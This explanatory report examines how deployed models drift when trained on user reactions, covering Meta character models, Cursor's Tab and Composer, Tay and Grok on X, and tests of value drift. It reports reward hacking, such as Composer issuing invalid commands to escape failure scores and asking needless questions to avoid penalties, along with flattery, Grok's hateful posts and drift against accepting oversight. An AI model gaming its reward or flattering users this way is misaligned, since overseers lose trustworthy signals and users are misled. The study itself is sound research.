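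The reward model strongly preferred the answers version 12 gave users, but people used the characters less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and decided that it should prefer a new version at most 65% of the time, and ideally 60%. They write that later versions kept to this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user conversations and had the largest gain in breadth. A wide gap in this rate between the two kinds of conversation looks like a better warning sign, since version 12's gap of 27 points was by far the largest. But this rule is tentative, because version 12 was the only clear failure.

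The researchers decided not to use predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They had found that people often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Users also tend to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, which favours long answers over useful questions. Han and colleagues found the first pattern with hearts in a different Meta product.

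A model can also pick up a habit from past conversations, even when the reward does not favour it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so it could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the training conversations. Filtering what the reward model sees would not prevent this, so they began cleaning the conversations as well.

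Meta also had a commercial reason to train on recent conversations. Reinforcement learning on conversations with the latest version led to 10.6% more depth than training on conversations with older versions. Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time on a test from that period, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the next three batches. An owner therefore can't easily prevent drift by keeping an old reward model, because it may do little better than chance on newer conversations.

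The design included some protection against accumulated drift. Fine-tuning started from Llama 3.1, apparently for every version. Restarting this way limited drift in the experiments by Roe and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. But earlier versions could still influence later ones through the selected answers and conversation histories. The reinforcement learning penalty was also tied to a moving average of the initial and intermediate models, which restrains change less than a fixed reference would.

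Nie and colleagues tracked unnecessary refusals, preachy answers and failures to stay in character, and say that the faults they monitored usually disappeared within a few versions. Engineers had to intervene to correct them. For emojis, for example, they changed the annotation guidelines and the data. All models had to pass safety tests before release, but the published results by version don't include a rate of harmful answers. Because engagement was the goal, a version that made people more dependent on a character could have counted as a success.

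### Coding tools and more checkable signals

Programmers can check a model's work more easily than people seeking comfort or conversation can, so their reactions might be a safer reward for training. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has used programmers' reactions to retrain two of its models at very short intervals.

Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe in 2025 how they trained it on which suggestions users accepted. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

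0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent when *p* is below 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with fewer unwanted ones in between. The account mentions no side effects.

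Cursor's other model, Composer, edits code and runs commands for the user. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they could release a retrained version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for serious regressions. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The report gives no margins of error.

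Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. It has to issue commands in a fixed format to read files or run programs, and the engineers had been discarding training examples with invalid commands. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that those examples wouldn't count against it. The engineers fixed this by scoring examples with invalid commands as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Monitoring showed that it was editing code much less often, and the engineers changed the reward.

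Meta's models trained on heart reactions asked too few questions, while Composer asked too many. Both faults came from details of how each company recorded users' reactions, and would have been hard to predict from what users wanted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done complain when a model cheats, and each complaint serves as a bug report. This is plausible for missing edits, which a programmer will notice, but less convincing for flattery, because users may enjoy it and not complain.

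Even for code, the rate at which users accept suggestions can be a misleading measure of quality. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that training its Copilot tool for the highest acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub also began counting how much of the accepted text stayed in the code. This measure is harder to game, but bad code can also remain if nobody reviews it.

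Short intervals also speed up drift. At Composer's fastest pace, the 22 rounds in Hardt's example would take less than five days instead of more than four years. Engineers can correct a fault just as quickly, but only after they have found it.

### Changes that these reports can miss

Employees wrote all of these reports, and their companies chose what to publish. The public had seen GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI explained it. Meta and Cursor describe faults that they had noticed and, in most cases, corrected. A company would have little reason to describe a fault that it had left in place because it raised engagement.

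A/B tests are limited in a different way, because they record only short-term user behavior. None of the reports compares how a model answered a fixed set of contested questions before and after retraining, so we can't tell from them whether its positions changed. Averages can also hide harm to a small group, as they did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

Most of the tests compared a new version with the one it would replace, which makes slow change hard to see. In Meta's character model, for example, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, but no single version raised it by more than 7.4 percentage points. Nie and colleagues wanted a more positive tone and tracked it throughout, so this was not value drift. But an unwanted trait could grow in the same way if nobody tracked it.

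## The record of Grok on X and of Tay on Twitter

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it 16 hours later. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute, and some of the tweets were racist or denied the Holocaust. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, now answers users on X, formerly Twitter. Unlike the chat and coding products in the company reports, both models posted in public while drawing on what users wrote. But Microsoft and xAI also changed the models while they were running in public.

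### How Tay learned

Tay was an experiment in "conversational understanding" that imitated a teenage girl's slang, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise from Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) calls Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning, and Microsoft said that some replies were inappropriate "as it learns".

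Many of Tay's worst tweets required no learning, because users told it to repeat after them and it did. Other tweets are harder to explain. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up." It could have learned this from a user earlier that day, or from the public text that Microsoft had used to build it.

Microsoft also shaped Tay's answers directly. Tay gave safe, prepared replies about some sensitive subjects, such as the police killing of Eric Garner. Later in the day it posted several nearly identical tweets rejecting Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, which led some journalists to suspect that staff had intervened.

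Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online a week later. It began tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Each tweet contained Tay's own username, so Tay may have been replying to itself, with only its own tweets and no users' tweets entering its context.

Tay shows how quickly users can push a public chatbot into saying offensive things. It never reached a second version, so its record leaves open whether the users' influence would last through retraining. There is also no evidence that likes or retweets served as a reward.

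### What Grok's owner discloses about training

The same company now owns Grok and X. xAI bought X in March 2025, SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business now calls itself SpaceXAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of the votes after the sale, which would let him set policy for the model, the feed and the data.

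The context channel is well documented. SpaceX advertises Grok's live access to about 350 million daily posts, which it says grounds the model in current knowledge and diverse viewpoints. SpaceX counts users' interactions with Grok as daily posts, and its count may also include posts written by AI. Some of the material Grok uses to stay up to date may therefore be its own output.

X posts are also part of Grok 4.5's pretraining data, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which was prepared for the European Union and updated on 12 August. The pretraining text totals more than 10 trillion tokens, but the summary doesn't give X's share. The first version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from five weeks earlier, mentioned only "social media posts". In both versions, the company promises not to train on data from X users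 who have opted out.

That opt-out also covers Grok's answers. On its help page, X says the setting allows training on a user's public data and on her "interactions, inputs, and results" with Grok. X turned the setting on by default without announcing it, and users noticed in July 2024, according to ABC News' *One Tech Tip*. The setting permits the company to train on Grok's answers but does not show that it does so. In its *xAI Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave xAI zero for identifying the usage data it trains on.

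Grok's posts probably make up little of X's text. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok replied to users 13,000 to 14,000 times an hour in autumn 2025. That is more than 300,000 replies a day, or about 0.1% of the 350 million daily posts that SpaceX reported the following year. If Grok's replies entered the training data in that proportion, then under Taori and Hashimoto's bound the model's lean could grow by at most about a thousandth of its initial exaggeration.

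Filtering could raise or lower the proportion. A filter for well-written text might favour Grok's complete sentences over users' fragments, while a filter for popular posts would remove most of its replies. The bound excludes posts by users who copy Grok's wording or views, and posts by other chatbots.

In the clearest case of Grok learning from Grok, which doesn't involve X, SpaceXAI used Grok 4.3 to write some of the training data for Grok 4.5. It then had Grok 4.5 rewrite the worked examples used to fine-tune Grok 4.6, and used model-based checks to remove bad ones, according to its *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). These examples mostly concerned science, programming and office work. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, this kind of imitation usually preserved or weakened a trait, so it is more likely to pass on an existing leaning than to create a new one.

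Grok 4.6 continued from Grok 4.5's weights, but Grok 4.7, released in September, has a new and larger base model, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that by 10 November Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning, with a revised fine-tuning dataset. A new base model does not inherit what earlier rounds of training left in the old weights, but its pretraining text can include more recent posts from X.

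The company also trains Grok on material from outside X, such as anonymized records of programmers' work in the code editor Cursor. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) reported in August that Musk had told SpaceX employees they would be Grok's "parents", because it would train on company data. Such data reduces X's influence on Grok, but it comes from people who work for X's owner.

The reaction channel is the least documented. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". The human signals could be judgements by paid staff, ratings from private chats or likes on X. SpaceXAI confirms in its training summary that it also trains on data from users of its other products, but doesn't mention likes or replies.

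When xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it reported that users preferred the new version about 65% of the time in blind comparisons on live traffic. If xAI uses such results to decide which version to release, it is running the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, even if it never uses clicks as a training reward.

### The feed ranker and its relation to Grok

X published the code for its main feed on 20 January 2026. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Musk promised updates every four weeks. X (2026) describes the feed's ranker as a "Grok-based transformer model" in its notes to a 15 May update. A transformer is the type of neural network used in most language models.

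The published code shows a ranker that orders posts by predicted engagement, and nothing in it shows the chatbot itself choosing what people see. The ranker's transformer code comes from Grok-1, the model xAI released openly. X (2026) explains in its technical documentation that engineers replaced the inputs and changed which parts of the input can affect one another, so that each candidate post's score doesn't depend on the other candidates.

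Two systems can share a design without sharing any weights, so a change in the ranker's weights wouldn't directly change Grok's values.

The ranker can still affect Grok indirectly, by influencing which conversations people join and which of Grok's replies they notice. Redact, which sells software for deleting posts, reports that opting out of model training doesn't stop Grok-powered recommendations from learning from a user's activity. Likes and replies therefore train a system on X, though not necessarily the one that writes Grok's posts.

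### What people ask Grok and how they react

Two studies published in 2026 examined Grok's public replies. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues collected 1,098,394 tweets from 182,707 conversations between March and early October 2025. Mei and colleagues sampled 41,735 English-language interactions between August and November, drawing from each hour of the day in proportion to Grok's use.

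In both studies, people often brought Grok into arguments. Migliarini and colleagues found that the most common subjects included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, vaccine safety and racial disparities. One user asked Grok to choose among three Nigerian presidential candidates by competence and credibility, and it picked Peter Obi. People ask private chatbots such questions too, but on X, supporters of the other candidates can read the answer and object.

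Mei and colleagues used a language model to sort the interactions into overlapping categories:

| Use | Share of interactions |
|---|---|
| Seeking information | 51.0% |
| Checking facts | 21.7% |
| Supporting the user's own argument | 18.9% |
| Debating with Grok | 13.5% |
| Asking for opinions or advice | 12.8% |
| Creative requests | 12.4% |
| Criticizing Grok | 7.9% |
| Asking about Grok or AI | 6.9% |

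About half of the requests came deep in a conversation, often after other exchanges with Grok. Some users quoted its earlier posts to win an argument. One built a case by repeatedly asking for ten more names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19. In such threads, Grok's past answers become part of the context for its next ones.

Mei and colleagues saw little flattery from Grok and noted that it often defended its position when users disagreed. Migliarini and colleagues found that users could get around its safety training by giving it a persona or writing in the tone they wanted back. The two findings are compatible, since a model can defend a factual claim and still copy the user's manner.

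Grok's replies drew less engagement than people's replies in the same conversations. Migliarini and colleagues left out the opening post of each thread, which usually gets far more attention, and compared the rest:

| Average per post | People | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Quotes | 0.55 | 0.68 |

After adjusting for differences between conversations, the researchers estimate that Grok's posts got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. They suggest that its neutral tone and lack of a social identity put people off. If that is right, a developer who rewarded Grok for replies would be training it to sound less neutral. But people quoted Grok at least as often as they quoted one another, so its words may spread further than one would expect from its likes.

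Mei and colleagues found that the average Grok reply had 0.78 likes after 48 hours, about a fiftieth of the figure in the other study, and that half the replies had 20 views or fewer. Their sample followed Grok's activity hour by hour, so it is probably closer to a typical reply, while the other study's sample probably contains more popular threads. They compared Grok's replies with opening posts, which had a median of 39,304 views, so the comparison doesn't test whether people prefer human replies.

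X could use likes as a reward even though Grok's replies get few of them. About a quarter of the sampled replies received at least one like. If that holds for all of Grok's replies, about 80,000 a day receive a like, whereas Meta's users gave a heart to only about one answer in 1,000. As in the simulations of recommender systems, these likes would depend on how many people saw a reply as well as on what those people prefer.

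Selection also happens in other ways. Grok answered only 62% of the posts that mentioned it. Within 48 hours, about 15% of the sampled replies could no longer be retrieved, and in most cases the researchers checked, the user's request had disappeared too. Users may delete requests for many reasons, but if unwelcome answers prompt some of the deletions, the replies that remain on X are already a selection of Grok's output.

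### Fact-checking and Community Notes

Users who doubt a post on X can ask Grok about it or propose a Community Note. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Grok's replies appear much faster than notes and don't need anyone's approval, so some people may ask Grok instead of writing a note.

NBC News reported in June 2025 that submissions to Community Notes had roughly halved since January, and Mei and colleagues came across users asking Grok why notes seemed to be declining. The timing fits a shift to Grok, but it also fits a loss of interest after the American presidential election. Tracking individual contributors could help separate the two explanations by showing whether people wrote fewer notes after they began asking Grok.

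If Grok replaces Community Notes, fewer readers may see corrections, because everyone who sees a post can see its published note, while Grok's answer is among the replies. But most proposed notes are never published, so the loss would be smaller than the difference in view counts suggests.

Community Notes and their ratings record what people with different politics accept as accurate. If contributors leave, or copy Grok's answers into their notes, X has less independent human judgement to check the model against.

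### The incidents of 2025

In 2025 Grok's behaviour on X changed abruptly several times. Such changes could come from an edit to its instructions, imitation of the posts it was answering, a search that found posts about Grok itself, or retraining. Of these, only retraining changes the model's weights. Imitation and search belong to the context channel, but an edit to the instructions does not.

The first incidents came from changes to Grok's system prompt. In February users discovered that the prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee, and the company removed the line. On 14 May Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific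 time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

The pattern in May fits xAI's explanation that someone changed Grok's prompt. If Grok had been imitating users, its opinions would have differed from thread to thread, and retraining would be hard to reverse within hours. xAI did not name the person responsible, but it promised stricter reviews and began publishing Grok's prompts, which SpaceXAI still lists among its public code. Outsiders can now check some edits, if the published prompt matches the one in use.

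The July incident also involved users' posts. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped Grok's text replies and explained four days later that an update to code that fed the bot had restored old instructions for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post in its answer, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

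According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its usual values and reinforce leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. If so, the edit strengthened the context channel. Grok was reading extremist posts as it wrote, so it didn't need to be retrained on them. The incident also resembles laboratory tests by Pan and colleagues, in which an agent told to increase engagement wrote more toxic tweets, although Grok, unlike that agent, was not tracking its own results.

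xAI insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Musk's account was different. He wrote on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please, which describes the model as much as its instructions. Both can be true, since a bad prompt does more damage if the model follows it readily. Running the same prompt and threads through several models would show how much each contributed, but xAI published no such comparison.

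Grok 4 came out on 9 July, and some users who asked for its surname got the answer "Hitler". On 15 July xAI said that the model has no surname, so it searched the internet and found the viral meme about "MechaHitler". This is plausible, because Grok 4 could search the web and X, the meme was widespread that week, and the question gave the model little else to look for. But xAI didn't publish the searches, so the evidence for this account is mostly the company's own statement.

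If the account is right, this is the most complete loop in Grok's public record. Grok wrote something, people and news sites repeated it, and a newer model read the repetitions and presented the claim as a fact about itself. The loop took about a week and required no training on the meme. Hiding Grok's own posts from its search would not have prevented it, because most of the repetitions came from people.

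When Simon Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it first searched X for posts on the subject by Musk, its owner. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes the model as designed to weigh posts by X users, including Musk. xAI attributed the behavior less to design than to the model's reasoning. According to the company, the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but had been built by xAI, so it looked for the company's or Musk's views in order to agree with them.

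xAI then changed the prompt. The new version told Grok to form its own view instead of relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and to distrust search results about its own identity. This addresses the surname problem directly. It does less about ordinary subjects, where Grok may not recognize that a post it has found repeats something it wrote.

No public evidence shows that retraining on X posts caused any of these incidents. The May and July incidents started and ended abruptly, which suggests causes outside the weights. In June 2025 Musk announced that Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train on the result, and he asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for its training. If xAI had carried this out, any resulting shift would have been at least partly intended.

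A later case is harder to classify. In November 2025 Grok praised Musk extravagantly, telling users, for example, that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, in which users word their questions to produce such answers. Imitation could explain some of the replies, but so could a bias towards Musk from training or search.

### How Grok's answers moved between versions

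The New York Times tested Grok's political answers in 2025 using 41 questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third of the questions, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

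On 10 July, Grok named misinformation and polarization as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. Within a day of his complaint, the next version named low birth rates instead.

Such a rapid change almost certainly came from new instructions rather than value drift. The shifts to the left are more interesting because xAI presumably didn't intend them. They suggest that when an owner changes a model's answers on one subject, its answers on other subjects can move differently. These shifts would count as drift only if they survived a change of prompt, and testing that requires asking each version the same questions with no system prompt.

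xAI's safety tests cover more versions, though not political opinions. In an automated audit, another model put Grok in scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour. The xAI system card gives these rates:

| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Helping when the system prompt is overridden | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Validating a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |

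Two of the three rates rose in Grok 4.1 and then fell below their original level in Grok 4.20, so they reversed rather than drifting steadily. Users preferred Grok 4.1 in live tests, yet it was twice as likely as Grok 4 to validate delusions. That fits the worry about rewarding what users like, but the versions differed in many other ways. xAI credits the fall in Grok 4.20 to training against flattery.

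xAI attributes the rise to 32% in the second row to better instruction-following, which made the model more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. A bad edit like the one in July 2025 could therefore have a larger effect on the newer model, unless other safeguards catch it.

In another test, xAI gives Grok two versions of the same conversation in which the user holds opposite beliefs, for example about whether aliens are real. The answers differed substantially in 36% of pairs with Grok 4 and 35% with Grok 4.20. Anyone who tracks Grok's values through its public posts therefore has to account for who is asking. If more conservatives start using Grok, its posts could move to the right even if the model doesn't change.

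### What remains undisclosed

Neither the training summary for Grok 4.5 nor the Grok 4.20 system card mentions removing Grok's own posts from the training data. SpaceXAI describes filters for quality, safety, illegal content and personal information, any of which might remove some of those posts by chance. The table shows the public record as of late 2026.

| Part of the loop | Documented | Inferred | Undisclosed |
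|---|---|---|---|
| Reading posts while answering | Grok has live access to X and answers inside threads | Memes about Grok can change what it says about itself | How its search chooses among posts |
| Training on X posts | SpaceXAI used them for Grok 4.5 and excluded users who opted out | New base models take in more recent posts | X's share of the training text |
| Grok's own posts | X's settings permit training on Grok's answers | They make up about 0.1% of posts on X | Whether SpaceXAI removes them, or other people's copies of them |
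| Likes and replies | X's feed ranker predicts engagement | Grok's replies get enough likes to train a reward model | Whether likes or replies are part of Grok's reward |
| Feed ranker | Its transformer code comes from Grok-1 | Its weights are separate from the chatbot's | How much it affects who sees Grok's replies |
| Training on other Grok output | Grok 4.3 wrote data for Grok 4.5, which wrote examples for Grok 4.6 | Existing leans may carry over | How much of the training data Grok wrote |
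| Incidents of May and July 2025 | xAI attributed both to changed instructions | In July, Grok also imitated hostile threads | How other models would have behaved with the same prompts |
| Political answers | They moved in both directions by July 2025 | Changes within a day came from prompts | Whether the leanings in the weights changed |

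## Measurements of value change across model versions

Tests of Grok's public answers could not show whether its weights had changed. To show that a closed loop has changed a deployed model's values, researchers have to measure a change larger than chance would produce, then show that the values would have changed less if the model had never learned from its own influence on the platform. They now have good methods for measuring change, but no one appears to have published that second comparison for a real platform.

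### The smallest drift a test can detect

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so two tests of an unchanged model rarely give the same score. Kaplan built a test of disposition that measures this noise along with the drift. It has three groups of questions:

- Self-interest: does the model turn down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require? (30 questions)
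- Oversight: does it accept being stopped or modified? (30 questions)
- Harmful requests: does it refuse them? (35 questions)

Each question on self-interest and oversight comes in six wordings. A separate language model sorts the answers into categories, only one of which counts as aligned, so a hedged answer counts as not aligned. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The baseline was the version trained only on correct answers, because any fine-tuning can change a model. Training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

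Every version answered every question twice. A version's two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and only 2% to 16% from the judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge. The table gives the smallest drift, in percentage points, that the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
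|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. If the smallest drift that 30 questions can detect is 3.2 points, detecting a one-point drift takes about 300 questions. If the smallest is 6.5 points, it takes nearly 1,300.

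A feedback loop may well move a model by only one point per release. Kaplan's test would usually miss the change from one version to the next, but after four releases it would probably detect the difference from the original. An owner who wants to detect slow drift therefore has to keep the original model and retest it alongside each new version, preferably on the same server, since Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Variation this large would also make an estimate of feedback strength from three successive versions unreliable, unless the changes between them were much larger.

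### Drift that an overall score hides

Kaplan first used a broader set of 47 questions on seven dimensions. After Qwen was trained on purely harmful advice, its overall score fell by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4. The overall score alone showed no clear change, but Qwen's score fell by about 18 points on self-interest and by about 16 on oversight, although the oversight result was borderline.

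If researchers test many dimensions separately at the usual significance threshold, about one in 20 will appear to move by chance. A small test also tends to exaggerate the change in the dimension that moves most. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions on self-interest and oversight for the main experiments, where the same training lowered the self-interest score by 12 points, compared with 18 in the small test.

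A model's average political position can also hide shifts on individual issues. If its answers move right on the economy and left on abortion, as Grok's roughly did, the average may hardly change.

### Drift that reasoning hides

Qwen has a setting that lets it write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same weights with this setting on and off. The table shows the drift in self-interest in percentage points.

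| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the one trained on correct answers. With reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. In a separate run, about 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off in the middle, reduced this drift from 21 points to 5.

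The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers that followed, so it did not seem to hide bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that the training mainly changed how the model answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to take effect again.

Measurements of the model's internal activity agreed with the answers it gave with reasoning off. With 75% harmful content, the power-seeking measurement had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. These measurements also need a control, because correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking measurement, and the further shift from harmful content was only about half as large.

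A company whose model answers thousands of posts an hour may shorten or switch off the model's reasoning to save money. Tests of the model should therefore use the reasoning setting it posts with, as well as the default.

Kaplan also tried something close to the context channel, placing 100 harmful medical exchanges in Qwen's context as if Qwen had written the answers. Qwen's self-interest score changed by no more than 2.5 points, and it gave no harmful medical answers, though it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens. Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, the setting that had hidden most of the drift from training, so the result seems to offer only limited reassurance after Grok's behaviour in July 2025.

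### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Knowing when in training a model's values form helps show which channel could change them. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, sets these values quickly, and that models took on the stance of the examples. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% of those in the WildChat dataset were neutral, while 67% of those in the Alpaca dataset were supportive.

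The researchers then trained the models on two standard preference datasets, using three algorithms: PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that penalizes moving away from the starting model. DPO also uses the starting model as a reference, but SimPO does not. The table shows the largest change in the probability of any stance after training on UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets.

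| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. Most are small compared with the 0.38 shift that WildChat had caused on immigration, but the change of 0.27 is not.

The researchers attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style and length, and seldom in stance. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition. PPO's penalty seems to have prevented a shift, because a weaker penalty allowed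 more drift.

Whether training on people's reactions can change a model's values depends partly on whether those reactions vary with the stance an answer takes. When paid annotators compare two helpful answers, their choices may depend little on the answers' stances. Users who like posts they agree with could strongly favor some stances over others, even if the company only wanted to learn which answers were useful. The company could check for this before training by comparing the stances of liked and ignored answers.

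SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 rewrite example answers used to fine-tune Grok 4.6, so one version's writing entered the next version's training data at the stage that changed values fastest in these experiments. However, the experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and did not examine how pretraining forms values.

### When users and model reinforce each other

Qiu and colleagues describe the double-counting problem mathematically. In their setup, N − 1 users and one language model estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user makes a new, noisy measurement and combines it with the model's latest estimate. The model combines the users' estimates and returns the result to them.

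Suppose the model gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and users give the model's confidence a weight of λ₂. If each of the N − 1 users holds one unit of confidence, the model gains (N − 1)λ₁ units and passes (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units back to each user. If this product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so early errors outweigh all later evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will never settle on the true value in this case, and that it always will if the product is below 1.

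With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Large platforms have not necessarily crossed it, because people may trust a source less as the crowd behind it grows. Fact-checking and knowledge the model gets from elsewhere also work against lock-in, but the theory includes neither.

A second simulation used beliefs written in words. GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The people held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debate forum. The authority read everyone's beliefs and broadcast a combined statement, and each person then revised their own beliefs. On every topic, opinions ended up clustered near one end of the 0-to-1 scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

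The same small model filled every role in the simulation, so its leanings may have affected where opinions settled. No participant received new facts. The authority's weights never changed, so the experiment resembles the context channel more than retraining.

### ChatGPT conversations before and after updates

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, which covers 837,989 conversations by 167,062 people over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. Their measure of diversity is higher when concepts picked at random are farther apart in the tree. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

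The researchers examined three dates on which the site switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, looking for a kink, or sudden change in the slope of diversity over time. Most other influences change gradually and would not produce a kink on those dates. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. The site usually switched after OpenAI had released the new version, so publicity around the release is a less likely cause.

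The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for time, language and other differences. All six measures of diversity fell with updates, but only two of the decreases were statistically significant.

This is weak evidence for a loop, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from newer human data. It may write better code, for example, and so change what people use it for. The kinks suggest at most that updates affected what users wrote about. They do not show that retraining on users' messages was the reason. Over the whole year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among those to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

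The analysis also covers only the topics users write about, and someone who writes about fewer moral questions hasn't necessarily changed their mind on any of them. Qiu and colleagues propose a randomized experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for some people. This would test the model's effect on users, but testing users' effect on the next model would require retraining.

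### Why versions differ without a loop

Large changes between releases are common. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between adjacent generations of open chat models, using tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 expected from chance alone. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse. A shift of 8 points between two versions of a platform's model would not be unusual.

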